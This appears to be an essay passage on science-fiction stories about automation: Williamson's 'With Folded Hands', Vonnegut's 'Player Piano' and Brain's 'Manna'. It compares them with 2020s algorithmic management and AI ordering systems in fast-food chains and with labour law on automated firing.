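Williamson told McCaffery that he wrote the story just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made people afraid of what well-meant inventions might lead to. The plot grew out of an unfinished piece about an astronaut whose robot companion was physically superior to him. Much later he noticed a more personal source in his first three years, which he spent on a remote ranch in the mountains of Mexico, in a house with curtains instead of doors. His mother was afraid of scorpions, mountain lions and kidnappers, and kept him too long in a crib that his father had built. He granted that she meant well, since the house had a mud floor with scorpions on it, but the experience left him with a lasting distrust of "benevolent protection".

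He was less hostile to control in general than the story might suggest. In the same interview he said that total freedom could be as destructive as total control, and that people had probably become too pessimistic about technology.

The sequel makes the story's conclusion less clear. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, accepted the novelette and then suggested that Williamson look into psychic powers, which Joseph Rhine was investigating at Duke University. Williamson built them into *The Humanoids*, a novel that the magazine serialised in 1948. Kirkus Reviews calls the novel more hopeful than the original, but Williamson had intended the opposite. He had planned for the humanoids to acquire the psychic powers themselves and use them to brainwash everyone, with the outcome seen through the eyes of people who believed they were happy.

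Williamson came to think the published ending ambiguous and unsatisfactory. He saw reviews from about fifty newspapers, and no two reviewers read it the same way. Some of that confusion may come from the plan itself, because a contented character sounds much the same whether the humanoids have helped him or altered his brain. Williamson tried an alternative in *The Humanoid Touch* (1980), but *With Folded Hands* remained his favourite of his stories.

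## Player Piano (1952): work, rank and revolt

Kurt Vonnegut took the idea for *Player Piano* from a machine he saw at General Electric (GE). In 1947 he joined the company's publicity staff in Schenectady, New York, where he interviewed scientists and engineers about their inventions. Two years later he saw a computer-operated milling machine cutting rotors for jet engines, which had been very expensive work for machinists to do. In a 1973 interview quoted by Miller's Book Review, he recalled that the engineers already expected little boxes and punched cards to run all sorts of machines. He thought the idea made perfect sense and wasn't vicious, but he felt sorry for people who got their dignity from their work.

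Vonnegut attended Cornell and another school without graduating, but claimed a degree on his application form, according to Moon Traveller Herald (2024), a blog whose notes follow Charles Shields's biography. Such a lie would be harder in his novel, where people's records are patterns of holes in cards that machines read. One soldier alters his card with an icepick to get a promotion. The machines read the altered card as showing that he has had gonorrhoea twenty-six times, and then transfer him to the band as a trombonist.

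### Recording a machinist

The lathes that replay Rudy Hertz's movements had a real counterpart. In *Social Choice in Machine Design*, the historian David Noble describes record-playback control, which GE invented at Schenectady in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made a part by hand while the machine recorded his movements, which it could then repeat to make more parts. In the rival method, numerical control, a programmer described the part's shape mathematically and converted the description into commands for the cutting tool, so no machinist had to make the first part.

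A computer-run machine inspired Vonnegut, but the machines in his fictional factory replay a worker's recorded movements. According to an article on the news site Portside, a similar process produced the rolls for player pianos, which replay a pianist's performance with nobody at the keys.

In the novel, the recording takes one afternoon. A foreman picks out Rudy as his best man, and Proteus and his colleagues connect their recording apparatus to his lathe and later buy him a beer. Rudy doesn't quite understand what the apparatus is for, but he is proud to be chosen out of thousands. About thirteen years later, his tape runs fifty lathes, and Proteus could use it to make one shaft or a thousand. When the two men meet again in a bar, Rudy is old and confused. He shows Proteus off to the other customers, who remember what the recordings led to and meet his toast with silence. Rudy puts a nickel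 in the player piano and says it is as if a ghost were sitting there, playing his heart out.

In the novel, record-playback makes Rudy unnecessary, but some managers at the time seem to have worried that it would make men like him too important. Noble argues in *Forces of Production* that industry rejected methods as promising as numerical control because they left skilled workers in control of production, and managers wanted that control for themselves or their programmers.

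Both could be right, depending on how often the product changes. Ilium's lathes have made the same motor shaft for years, so recording Rudy's work for one afternoon is enough. A workshop that makes custom parts in small batches would need a new recording for each part, so it would have to keep employing someone like Rudy, who could bargain over his pay or refuse to make the recording. He would have much more power there than in Ilium, even though the machines obey equally well in both places.

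Numerical control was also harder than its backers expected. The US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on it from 1949 to 1959, and the military spent $62 million on development alone. The machines performed poorly and cost too much for small firms. Noble thinks the developers assumed programming would be trivial because they did not realise how much machinists knew from experience and had never written down.

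In an exchange in the New York Review of Books, two critics objected that Noble made automation sound too uniformly bad for workers. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company in Michigan, accepted that the aerospace industry had separated programming from metal cutting. But he said such large organisations had fewer than 10% of the numerically controlled machines in use. Most were in small job shops, where he thought they made workers more skilled. The journalist James Fallows admired Noble's history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers. Kuttner had a business interest in the question, but his point about small shops fits the comparison with Ilium. The same invention can take knowledge away from workers in one factory and add to it in another, depending on who does the programming.

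### Planning, tests and rank

EPICAC XIV, the computer in Carlsbad Caverns that sets refrigerator output, also does most of the other planning in the novel. Vonnegut had used the name in a 1950 short story, in which EPICAC falls in love with a mathematician and burns itself out on learning that she cannot love a machine. The novel's EPICAC has no such wishes. It calculates how many door knobs and packs of pinochle cards the country can have, and what they will cost. It also works out how many engineers and civil servants the economy needs, what IQ a person must have to count as useful, and how many soldiers and road menders the state can support.

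The president of the United States comes to Carlsbad Caverns to dedicate the new machine. He is a handsome former television performer who reads a speech that someone else wrote and stumbles over the word "chaos". Doctor Halyard, the State Department official guiding the Shah of Bratpuhr, reflects that politics and government now exist side by side with almost no connection. This suggests that voting gives the men on the road gang little power, since the president they help choose decides nothing that matters to them.

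The Shah kneels and asks the computer EPICAC an ancient riddle, which his people believe an all-wise god will one day answer. EPICAC hums but doesn't answer. The president explains that someone has to punch the question in first, and the Shah leaves calling the machine a false god.

Careers depend on tests. A man in a bar tells Proteus that his son has just taken the national examination, in which six hundred young people competed for twenty-seven college places, and failed. He asks whether there might be something at the Works for a boy who is clever with his hands. Proteus says that every job there requires a graduate degree, and suggests a repair shop. The man replies that every laid-off worker he knows had the same idea, and asks how many repair shops one town can support. (The son turns out to be imaginary. The man, James Lasher, is a minister and anthropologist who wanted to see how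 an engineer would respond.)

People who cannot compete with a machine and have no other income must choose between the Army and the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps, whose members call themselves the Reeks and Wrecks. Army service lasts twenty-five years. Private Hacketts, who has twenty-three left, drills with a wooden rifle because the government issues real ones only to soldiers overseas. The government has been cautious about weapons since workers rioted and smashed machines after the war.

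Anyone can look up anyone else's IQ at the police station. Lasher thinks ranking people by brains is only slightly better than ranking them by money. Either ranking is hard on the people at the bottom. His new acquaintance Ed Finnerty, an engineer who has just quit a powerful job in Washington, asks how anybody is supposed to raise his IQ.

A few people without degrees still have ordinary jobs, including bartenders, taxi drivers, police officers and some skilled craftsmen. They look down on the unemployed. The engineers think they have no reason to, because they kept their jobs only where machines would not be economical. But the engineers were wrong about bartenders at least once, when Proteus and his friends, as young men, designed a fully mechanised saloon with conveyor belts, germ-killing lamps and scientifically comfortable seats. Customers queued for blocks on the first day. Within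 a week or so, the saloon was having a busy day if five people came, while a dark, dirty bar with a probably dishonest bartender was thriving almost next door.

This episode fits poorly with the novel's general picture because it shows people preferring a human being to an efficient machine. An optimist could argue that as manufactured goods became cheaper, people would spend more on this kind of service and create many jobs in it. Vonnegut doesn't pursue the idea, and his characters have little money to spend on anything the planners haven't already chosen.

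### The Hagstrohms at home

The Shah asks to see the home of an average man, and the personnel machines pick Edgar Hagstrohm of Chicago. He has an IQ of 83, a wife, two children, two bedrooms and a three-year-old Chevrolet. He spent five years in the war, mostly overseas as a radio operator, and won a Silver Star. He now applies undercoats of paint for the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps.

The family lives in a steel house, one of three thousand in a development named after the Proteus family. The manager shows the visitors a radar oven that cooks anything in seconds, a washer that cleans clothes with sound waves, and an ironer that does an hour's work in three minutes. The Shah's interpreter keeps asking what Edgar's wife, Wanda, does after that, and what she is in such a hurry to get to. "Live!" says the manager. Wanda looks at the floor and says she watches television and spends time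 with the children.

The washer has been out of order for a month. Wanda has been doing the laundry in a tub while she waits for a part, and she says she doesn't mind because it gives her something to do. Her remark shows that what she lacks is work her family needs. She could do laundry by hand at any time, but it would be a hobby or a performance unless her family depended on her for clean clothes, as they do while the washer is broken.

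Halyard, the guide, is proud of the family's finances. Deductions from Edgar's pay cover the house, the furniture, the car, and health, life and old-age insurance. Whenever Edgar finishes paying for an appliance, the payroll machines replace it with a newer model. His standard of living keeps rising, and manufacturers know in advance what he will buy. Halyard says people used to buy on impulse, and he remembers a neighbour who spent all his money on an electric organ while still owning an old icebox and a kerosene stove.

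Edgar has thirty dollars left to spend as he likes, and he plans to spend it on Marion, his best friend's widow, with whom he is having an affair. He sympathises with the man who bought the organ. When the visitors leave, he tells Wanda that he is no good to anybody and that the only pleasures left for him are bad ones. She has guessed about Marion. She says she is the one who is no good, since even their small daughter could run the house. She says her mother and grandmother got fat too, but somebody needed them.

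Supper takes twenty-eight seconds. Wanda fiddles needlessly with the oven's dials to avoid being hugged. Edgar says he is going bowling with a friend. His daughter points out that the friend has other plans, and his son, who understands, lies to cover for him and looks at him with hatred. Then the Shah, on his way back to the limousine, taps on the window and cheerfully calls out his word for "live".

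The Hagstrohms have suffered every loss that machines can cause people except the loss of livelihood. They have almost everything a household could want, but no one depends on what either of them does, and they can choose how to spend only thirty dollars.

A sceptic would say that Edgar is making excuses, since busy people also have affairs. Wanda is more convincing because she has no affair to excuse and doesn't complain about the machines.

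### Whether people can get used to it

Proteus's wife, Anita, argues that nobody has lost anything. When he comes home upset about the boy who failed the test, she asks whether the boy is starving. He isn't, and she says he has the same food, clothes and housing he would have if he were running "a stupid machine" and fighting with the foreman. Proteus gives in at once and wishes it were a hundred years later, when everyone would be used to the change.

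Lasher has a better answer than Proteus. When he had a congregation, he used to tell people that their part in the economy was nothing compared with their relationship to God. Now that they have lost that part, most find that what remains is "just about zero". For generations, he says, their culture taught them to admire competition, productivity and usefulness, and then took away the means of achieving them.

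Proteus objects that the same people complained constantly about their jobs when they had them. Lasher replies that the damage began earlier. Even during the Second World War, newspapers credited production to know-how, and many workers barely understood the machines they tended or the things they were making. They had jobs but had already lost much of the feeling that they mattered. If he is right, keeping people employed would not have been enough to preserve that feeling.

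His account also leaves room for Proteus's hope. If people suffer because their upbringing taught them to value economic usefulness, parents and schools could teach the next generation to value something else. Later in the book, however, Lasher's own movement declares that people by their nature cannot be happy unless their activities make them feel useful. The misery would fade with time if it came from upbringing but not if it came from human nature. The novel only hints at which explanation is right. Young people in the bar, who cannot remember life before the machines, don't seem to like things much either.

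Meanwhile people invent substitutes. Luke Lubbock, a frail old man, leads one lodge's parade in a turban, then changes into another lodge's uniform in a booth in the bar. Between costumes, in his ragged underwear, he looks shrunken and meets nobody's eye. A young man called Alfy makes a living by betting that he can name the tune a band is playing on a muted television. He is extremely good at it and takes it very seriously. He used to hustle pool, but switched because a couple of hundred hustlers were competing where there was room for perhaps twenty.

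Alfy comes closer than anyone else in the book to being a happy man with a new occupation. His example shows that people can become absorbed in an activity that nobody would have thought of as work. But he has to win other people's money at it, and only a few players can be good enough to do that.

### The engineers' turn

A river separates the managers from everyone else, but machines threaten jobs on both sides. Bud Calhoun's own gadget put him out of work. Wartime managers had found that machines could do most secretarial work, and Anita, then a secretary, was about to lose her job when Proteus married her. Fred Garth, the manager of the Buffalo Works, has a secure position, but his son fails the national test again and breaks down. Garth goes to jail for damaging an oak tree that his fellow managers revere.

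Proteus expects worse to come. He tells his secretary that the first industrial revolution devalued muscle work and the second devalued routine mental work. He thinks computers like EPICAC have begun a third by devaluing human thinking in specialised fields. When she wonders whether "the real brainwork" will eventually be devalued too, he says he hopes not to be around to see it.

He has little reason to think his own rank will protect him. EPICAC determines how many engineers the country needs, and each improvement an engineer makes may reduce the number. An engineer can hardly refuse to make improvements, since the company would promote someone else, and most engineers enjoy the work anyway. Finnerty says the happiest time of his life was when he was too absorbed in inventing to notice anything else.

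### The Ghost Shirt Society

Lasher, Finnerty and a political scientist called Ludwig von Neumann lead a secret movement, the Ghost Shirt Society. It takes its name from the shirts that Native Americans in the Ghost Dance movement wore around 1890, which they believed would stop bullets. Proteus's superiors want him to join as a spy, but he becomes the Society's figurehead instead, largely because his name is famous. The leaders send out a manifesto over his signature while he is asleep.

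The manifesto is more moderate than the revolution that follows. It grants that superior machines saved American lives in the war and that replacing people is not necessarily bad. But it calls it lawless to introduce machines whenever they are economical, without regard for what people want or how the change will affect their lives. It proposes putting people back in charge of machines and studying the effects of each new technology before deciding whether to introduce or withhold it. Many governments apply roughly that procedure to medicines.

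The manifesto does not explain who would decide. At his trial for treason, the prosecutor asks Proteus which machines he wants to destroy, and he answers, "That would have to be worked out." He wants Americans to agree to limits first. Yet the machines are so entangled with the government that he privately accepts the need to seize power, and the manifesto allows for force if other means fail. The authorities classify the manifesto as top secret and refuse to reply. One of the most senior engineers in the region reads it, clears out his desk and leaves.

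The Society recruits through the lodges, which already have uniforms, ranks and members with little else to do. In Ilium the leaders mark a dozen targets on a map, including the police station and the Works. They plan for their followers to capture these with as little damage as possible, and for people to then gradually replace the automatic controls.

Instead the crowd destroys nearly everything. Von Neumann says the destruction has all the characteristics of a lynching. Rioters burn buildings and blow up the sewage plant and the petrol tanks. When Proteus tries to save the bakery because the town will need bread, someone asks whether it isn't a machine. A man jailed earlier for smashing a talking traffic-safety box outside his bedroom uses a shotgun to shoot only those boxes. Somebody breaks Proteus's arm with a rock. A stampede of lodge members knocks Finnerty down while he is explaining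 that people should decide calmly which machines to keep.

The revolt fails almost everywhere else. The team that was supposed to destroy EPICAC had an accident with nitroglycerine and Coke bottles. The authorities surround Ilium and threaten a six-month blockade unless the rebels give up their leaders. Lasher then admits he never thought they had more than one chance in a thousand, but he wanted the record to show that they had tried.

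The other leaders briefly hope to use the blockade to show how well people can live with almost no machines. Then they drive past the wrecked railway station and see an excited crowd around a vending machine for Orange-O, a drink that only one man in the country was known to like. Bud Calhoun has got it working with help from the former millwright who once mended Proteus's car with a piece of his hatband. The millwright was miserable when they first met, but now he is beaming. Proteus supposes that he is happy because he is doing what he most likes to do with his hands, "replacing men like himself with machines". The two men move on to the ticket machine. A teenager asks the leaders whether they have seen a small electric motor, because he wants to build a gadget that plays the drums.

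The leaders drive to the roadblock to surrender. Proteus starts to propose a toast to a better world, thinks of the people at the station, and drinks to the record instead.

### Readings of the ending

Readers have disagreed about what defeats the revolution. Miller's Book Review blames human nature. The manifesto declares that there must be virtue in imperfection, inefficiency and stupidity, since people have all three, and in this reading the rebellion fails because the rebels have them too. That explanation fits the sewage plant and the nitroglycerine very well, but it fits Bud and the millwright less well because they are being skilful and patient.

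Electric Literature's *How Kurt Vonnegut Predicted the Automation Crisis* (2019) presents the novel as rejecting two policies. Continuing to automate while giving people pointless jobs produces the resentment that feeds the revolt, and smashing the machines ends in defeat. A solution would have to aim at human dignity, but the essay concedes that Vonnegut did not say how. It also criticizes a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as the Reeks and Wrecks without the manual work. That comparison may be unfair, because people with a basic income could choose their own occupations, which Edgar Hagstrohm cannot do.

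Moore (2019), in *The Price of Mechanization*, puts most of the blame on power. In this reading, a few organisations use automation to hide how much control they have gathered, and the opposition then sets up hierarchies of its own. Much in the book supports this. People, not machines, decided that a mechanic must have a graduate degree. Proteus calls the requirement policy and says he didn't make it. The rebels write a letter protesting against changing people's lives without asking them, but they put Proteus's name to it without asking him.

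But the scene at the station is hard to explain by power alone. Nobody in authority has told Bud to fix the Orange-O machine, no company will profit from the repair, and the crowd surely does not want the drink for its taste. He and the millwright fix the machine because the work is interesting and people are cheering them on. If the two of them represent people in general, removing the managers would not stop people from inventing machines that do away with work.

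The scene also partly supports the manifesto, though the revolt's leaders are too disappointed to notice. People are happy because they have something useful to do for the first time in years. But their satisfaction depends on a shortage of working machines, and every repair makes the shortage smaller. Wanda was in the same position with her broken washer. A town of Bud Calhouns could enjoy itself for months, but it would then need another riot to give it more machines to repair.

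Proteus concludes that the people of Ilium are eager to rebuild "the same old nightmare". He may be giving up too soon. They have restored a drinks machine and are starting on a ticket machine, but they have not brought back the personnel cards, the degree requirement or EPICAC. If Moore is right that the old society's worst feature was its concentration of control, the same machines might be tolerable under different rules, though no one in the book gets the chance to try this.

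### The first readers

The New York Times reviewed the novel in August 1952 and called it skilful, lively and fun. According to Electric Literature, the reviewer left open whether Vonnegut was a trustworthy prophet but was sure he was a sharp-eyed satirist. In 1954 a paperback publisher reissued the novel as *Utopia 14*, hoping to attract science-fiction readers. Vonnegut later said he had learned from reviewers that he was a science-fiction writer, and had cheerfully stolen the plot from *Brave New World*.

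Proteus credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener with the idea that the second industrial revolution devalued routine mental work. Wiener was a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and had published economic warnings of his own. Moon Traveller Herald reports that he saw the novel's galleys and objected to Vonnegut's use of the name von Neumann. The real John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design early computers, was alive and famous at the time.

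Six years after *Player Piano*, the English sociologist Michael Young published *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958), another satire about a society that ranks people by ability. William Deresiewicz compares the two books in *Left Behind* (The American Scholar). In both, automation has made most people superfluous, and a small class of highly trained, well-paid technocrats rules them. Young's title named the arrangement Lasher complains about in the bar. A meritocracy can be harder to bear than a class system based on birth, because people who fail have official evidence that they deserved to fail.

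Deresiewicz also points out that both books assume everyone will receive some of what the machines produce. Both authors were writing while governments were building welfare states, and they imagined people who felt useless but did not starve.

### What the good years refute

The main objection to the novel as a forecast is that the economy soon moved in the opposite direction. According to *Technology's Revenge* in The Wilson Quarterly, for about twenty years Vonnegut seemed as if he could not have been more wrong. Between the Second World War and the early 1970s, rich countries created large numbers of well-paid jobs for people of average skill and education, the kind of job that machines had eliminated in Ilium. The writer Tom Wolfe remarked that nobody in America could use the word "proletarian" with a straight face any more. Economists, most of whom had never taken fears about automation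 seriously, felt vindicated.

This is strong evidence against some of what the novel implies. Factories automated a great deal in those years without making average workers unemployable, so better machines don't necessarily lead to mass uselessness. Vonnegut makes that result look inevitable by fixing the number of jobs. EPICAC sets both output and staffing, so every job a machine takes leaves one fewer for people. In a real economy, cheaper refrigerators leave people with money to spend on other things, which somebody has to make or do. New firms can also hire people without a central computer's approval.

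The novel's timing was wrong too, although by less than this suggests. According to Electric Literature, Vonnegut's foreword sets the story a generation or more in the future, and the plot needs a third world war to empty the factories of workers first. Still, in 1972 the country was not becoming more like Ilium.

Part of the reason is that the machines were much less capable than Vonnegut's. Noble's account of numerical control describes ten years of expensive trouble with a single kind of machine tool, partly because programmers lacked knowledge that machinists had. The post-war boom therefore shows what happens when machines can do some of an average person's work, but not what would happen if they could do nearly all of it. In that case, the new jobs that cheaper goods create might go to machines as well.

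That defence leaves the prediction without a date. If it begins "once machines can do nearly everything", its supporters can postpone it whenever the jobs fail to disappear. Electric Literature's case that Vonnegut was a trustworthy prophet has this weakness. The essay relies on forecasts from 2018 and 2019, including one that automation would eliminate 40% of the world's jobs within about fifteen years. The novel's agreement with such forecasts is not yet evidence for either, and a research survey the essay cites put the share of jobs at risk anywhere from 14% to 54%.

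His technical predictions have held up better. Robotics Through Science Fiction, a robotics teacher's site, credits him with anticipating machines that play checkers, diagnose illnesses, make recommendations and learn by demonstration, as Rudy's lathes do. Learning by demonstration was hardly a prediction, since GE had a working version before he began the book. But he saw that the method could spread far beyond the machine shop. Miller's Book Review observes that in recent years AI has increasingly automated intellectual work as well, much as Proteus feared.

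The boom has little bearing on the novel's other claims, which are not about the number of jobs. Lasher believed that workers had lost the sense of mattering while they were still employed, and high wages are not evidence against that. Ranking people by test scores can humiliate those at the bottom even when there is full employment. The years before 1972 also don't show whether the Hagstrohms would be content, since few families then had a secure income and nothing useful to do. Studies of people who lose their work but keep an income are a better test of that.

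The novel may have been too hopeful in one respect. Its government taxes the machines and uses the revenue to give every family a house, a car and an ultrasonic washer, though the machines would run just as well if their owners kept the money. Deresiewicz, writing with cities like Detroit and Camden in mind, doubts that people displaced by automation today can count on anything similar.

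## Manna (2003): software bosses and the ownership of robots

The owners of the machines in *Manna* are less generous than the government in *Player Piano*. They keep almost everything the machines make, and people without work get a bunk, a television and three fifteen-minute meals a day. Marshall Brain moves his narrator to a second country, where everybody owns an equal share of the robots and life is very good. He uses the two countries to argue that people's lives after automation depend mostly on who owns the robots. Brain founded the website How Stuff Works and had long advocated a basic income, according to Widerquist, who reviewed the book for other supporters of the idea.

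### Four versions of a manager

The first Manna system is an ordinary PC in the back corner of a Burger-G restaurant in Cary, North Carolina. It is connected to the cash registers, so it can count customers and predict when the trash bins will fill up, and to the time clock, so it can track who is at work. Customers can press help buttons on the bins and in the restroom. The software keeps a list of several hundred tasks and assigns them one at a time. When a worker named Jane cleans the restroom, it tells her to put out the warning cone, waits for her to say "OK", and gives her the next step. Afterwards it sends a colleague to check the mirror and the floor. The narrator, Jacob, finds the first few minutes after a shift disorienting because he has to start thinking again.

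Version 2.0 can use the telephone and email to remind people to turn up, find substitutes for those who don't, and call in extra staff when the restaurant is busy, as a human manager would. As later versions give people more reason to fear losing their jobs, the calls become harder to refuse. Brain explains that when Manna asks whether someone can help, they are expected within ten minutes. If business slows down, Manna sends them home again, and the printed schedule on the refrigerator becomes a poor guide to when people will work.

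Version 3.0 can fire people. A friend of Jacob's arrives late for the third time and works normally for about half an hour. Then the voice directs him to the back of the store, where a security guard is holding three sheets of paper. The voice reads him his dismissal paragraph by paragraph, citing the employee manual, and has him confirm each one. On the way to his car, it tells him to look down, make no gestures and speak to nobody. The guards, who also wear headsets, say nothing. After the story spreads, people who have been late before and are running late again phone in and quit.

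Version 4.0 of Manna can hire contractors. It decides that the parking lot needs new lines, collects bids, checks references and pays a deposit, all in less than ten seconds. It also enforces task times. If a worker takes 4 minutes 10 seconds over a job, Manna tells them that the industry average is 3 minutes 30 seconds, and it fires anyone who consistently lags.

An average is a harsh standard because it gets stricter each time a slow worker is fired. Suppose three cleaners take three minutes, three and a half minutes and four minutes. The average is three and a half, so the slowest cleaner loses the job. The average of the other two is three and a quarter, so the middle cleaner is now too slow despite working at the same speed. Jacob compares the system to an assembly line that the company can speed up, but under a rule like this the required pace would rise without anyone at the company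 having to decide to raise it.

None of these versions disobeys Burger-G. A strict human manager would also have warned latecomers and complained about slow mopping, but could not have watched fifty people every second. The money goes to the owners, and by this point the founder of Burger-G is making $100 million a year. Yet Jacob sometimes talks as if the software were in charge, saying the system gave Manna far too much power.

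### How a performance record holds down pay

Manna records how punctual and fast workers are, how soon they answer email and how customers rate them. Companies trade these records freely, and any other Manna system can retrieve them when someone applies for a job. Workers who are slow or untidy are soon blacklisted, and nobody will hire them. They can get off the blacklist once or twice, but after that they end up sleeping on a friend's sofa or living with their parents again. By this point in the story, the software manages about half of the workers in the United States.

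Nearly everyone Manna manages earns the minimum wage, but shared records alone would not cause this. The records also show who is fast and reliable, so a rival chain that wanted the best cleaners in Raleigh could identify them at once and offer them more than Burger-G pays.

Two other features of the story prevent this. The headset leaves little difference between a good worker and an average one; as Jacob's friend Brian says, it doesn't matter whether you are a hard worker or a slacker. Employers can also choose from plenty of unemployed people, because the chains have cut their managers, companies have moved office work overseas, and machines have taken over the checkouts. This surplus of workers keeps pay low, so deleting the blacklist's records would make it safer to refuse a ten-minute summons but would do little for wages. If workers were scarce, a good record might even raise a worker's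 pay.

The headset then spreads to better-paid jobs. A hospital divides heart surgery into steps and assigns each surgeon just one, such as opening the chest. It then trains lower-paid technicians to do each step and keeps one surgeon to oversee them and handle emergencies. Errors almost disappear, which is good for patients. This is the kind of deskilling people worry about in colonoscopy, except that here the hospital plans it. Brain doesn't say where the next emergency surgeon will learn the job once technicians do all the routine operations.

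### Headsets in real restaurants

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, time, rate or discipline human work. Fast-food chains were using several parts of it by 2026, sixteen years after the software in Brain's story launches.

Burger King's version even talks to workers through a headset. *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) describes a trial of a voice called Patty in 500 American restaurants. Employees can ask Patty how to make a menu item. Patty alerts the manager if the drinks machine is low on Diet Coke or a customer scans a code to report a messy bathroom, much as the help buttons alert Manna. It can also track how often employees say words such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you".

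Burger King told the Associated Press that Patty was meant as a coaching tool and "it's not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts". It called the key words one of many signals that help managers understand patterns of service. According to Deseret News (2026), the system listens only from when a customer pulls into the drive-through until the interaction ends, so it doesn't hear all employees' conversations. Ellichipuram (2026) reports that managers can see how their outlet scores on friendliness, and that Burger King's digital chief said the company had consulted franchise owners and customers on how to measure it.

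On this account, the most important difference is that Patty gives information to a manager, while Manna replaces the manager. But the company's assurance is about its intentions, which could change more easily than the equipment. Manna, too, could not fire anyone until version 3.0.

A pizza-delivery system comes closer to the story. Waite (2026), in *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers' Every Move*, interviewed Corrin Kearney, who delivers for a Domino's in North Texas. The store asked Kearney to install an app on their own phone that uses technology from the company Drivosity. The app scores every trip from 0 to 100 on speed, acceleration, braking and cornering, and the store shows the results on a leaderboard. Kearney says that managers expect scores above 85, write up drivers who fall short and eventually lock them out of the Domino's system. Drivosity also sells a feature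 that times how fast employees walk from the store to their car and back. In the story, Brian's supercentre introduces the same measurement around the time of version 4.0.

Kearney's complaint, however, is that the software works badly, whereas Manna's instructions work very well. Drivers can lose points for braking to avoid a collision or accelerating to merge onto a highway. The store presumably does not want its drivers to crash, so the score is a small example of a misspecified objective. Better engineering could make the score fairer, but drivers would still be ranked on the same leaderboard. This is one driver's account of one store, and neither Domino's nor Drivosity answered Waite's request for comment. QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026), a trade publication's summary of the same reporting, says more generally that such scores can affect scheduling,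 discipline and job security.

Nothing in these accounts resembles the shared blacklist, without which a fired worker can still apply at the restaurant across the road.

### Relief from the headset

Other chains use AI to take a task away from their workers. Taco Bell's system takes drive-through orders, so employees no longer have to do it over a headset during the dinner rush. In PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026), the chief legal officer of Yum Brands, which owns the chain, says the easier job is helping to keep staff. The software's vendor reports early signs of lower turnover at more than 890 drive-throughs that use it, with sales as good or better. About 3.5% of workers in accommodation and food services quit in a single month, the highest rate of any American industry.

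Both the company and the vendor have an interest in saying so, and the stores that got the system first may have differed from the rest. The claim is still plausible. Jacob and his co-workers also felt relieved at first, because the job did get easier. A low quit rate could mean that workers have nowhere better to go, as in *Manna*. But that would not explain a difference between Taco Bell stores in similar towns, if a careful comparison showed that workers with the system quit less than workers without it.

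An older study offers firmer evidence that monitoring can help workers. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Pierce, Snow and McAfee examined 392 restaurants whose owners had installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell and sales rose, mainly because existing staff changed their behavior, and workers earned more in tips. The tips may be crucial, because monitoring that raises output is much better for workers who are entitled to a share of it. A waiter who sells more food automatically gets part of the extra money, while the Burger-G crew nearly double their output for the same hourly wage.

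Managers have mixed feelings about such tools. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a survey in 2025 of managers, but not the workers under them, at more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Most of the American and European firms used some form of algorithmic management, but fewer than half of the Japanese ones did. Managers often thought it improved their decisions, but many also worried about unclear accountability, software whose logic they could not easily follow, and poor protection of workers' health.

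Order-taking systems are spreading quickly. *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the chain's system takes 1.1 million orders a month and that the number needing help from the crew has halved since January. *McDonald's testing AI drive-thru order-taking system called ArchIQ at five locations* (Stimson, 2026) reported on McDonald's trial in June 2026, and by September the company had announced an American rollout starting in 2027. ArchIQ will also track stock and check bags before they leave the window, a job that Manna gives to the crew. McDonald's says ArchIQ will free at least 50 hours of labour per restaurant each week, but *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the company's figures as unaudited.

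Fifty hours is a little more than one full-time job. The restaurant's owner decides whether to use that time to shorten queues, make shifts easier or employ one fewer person. McDonald's has also promised its franchisees $8.5 billion in support through 2036, partly for modernising restaurants and deploying AI (Revell, 2026, *McDonald's to spend $8.5B on revamping restaurants, tech and franchise support*). The company hopes that ArchIQ, together with savings on supplies and marketing, will bring each American restaurant about $100,000 a year in extra cash.

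### What the law requires of a firing

Most workers in New York City are employed at will, which means an employer can fire them without giving a reason, as long as the firing does not break laws against discrimination and retaliation. Fast-food workers are an exception. The New York City Comptroller's *Open for Business* (2025) explains that the city was the first in the country to require just cause for firing them. Such a rule might not protect Jacob's friend, who had been late three times, but it would be more useful to a driver with a low score for braking in time.

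The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses the automated dismissal of people who get their work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account or end their contract. The worker can demand an explanation and ask the platform to review the decision.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. A directive binds governments, so in a country that has missed the deadline, a rider generally can't enforce it against a private company and must rely on existing national law. The directive would also probably not cover Burger-G, which employs its own crews in its own restaurants. The EU's data protection law covers ordinary employers and limits important decisions that software makes alone, but it has exceptions.

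A rule requiring a human to make the decision is also easy to satisfy without changing much. As a driver captain, Kearney has to write up other drivers over scores Kearney considers unfair, and a person in that job can sign dismissals too. The rule helps only if the reviewer has the time and authority to overrule the score, and no reason to fear a bad score in turn. Even then, the rule doesn't change the target, so a conscientious reviewer might confirm that a worker took forty seconds too long to mop the floor.

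### From managing workers to replacing them

Burger-G still needs people in the first two chapters because its software cannot see. In the third chapter, researchers connect 1,000 video game consoles to make a vision system that costs $500,000. A few years later, a chip company sells a much better design for $8,000, and hundreds of manufacturers bring out robots that can clean, cook, paint and stock shelves. Burger-G builds its first fully robotic restaurant where it first tried Manna, and Manna gives the robots their instructions.

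The software had already divided every job into steps that required almost no judgement, so that it could direct a fifteen-year-old through a headset, and a robot could follow the same steps. Jane had in effect helped to write the instructions for her replacement, much as Rudy Hertz did at his lathe, though it took longer.

Robots also take away the workers' last bargaining power. Brian could be fired at any moment, but if everyone in his store had taken off their headsets at once, the shelves would have emptied. After the robots arrive, a walkout would cost the company nothing. The change also comes fast, since about half of American workers hold low-paid service jobs that the new robots can do.

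Real fast-food chains have automated work in a different order from the story. Brain treated vision as the obstacle and conversation as fairly easy for a machine that only gives instructions. In 2026, AI was taking customers' orders in English and Spanish while people still fried the food and handed over the bags. Employees who mainly talk to customers may therefore lose their jobs before those who mop the floors.

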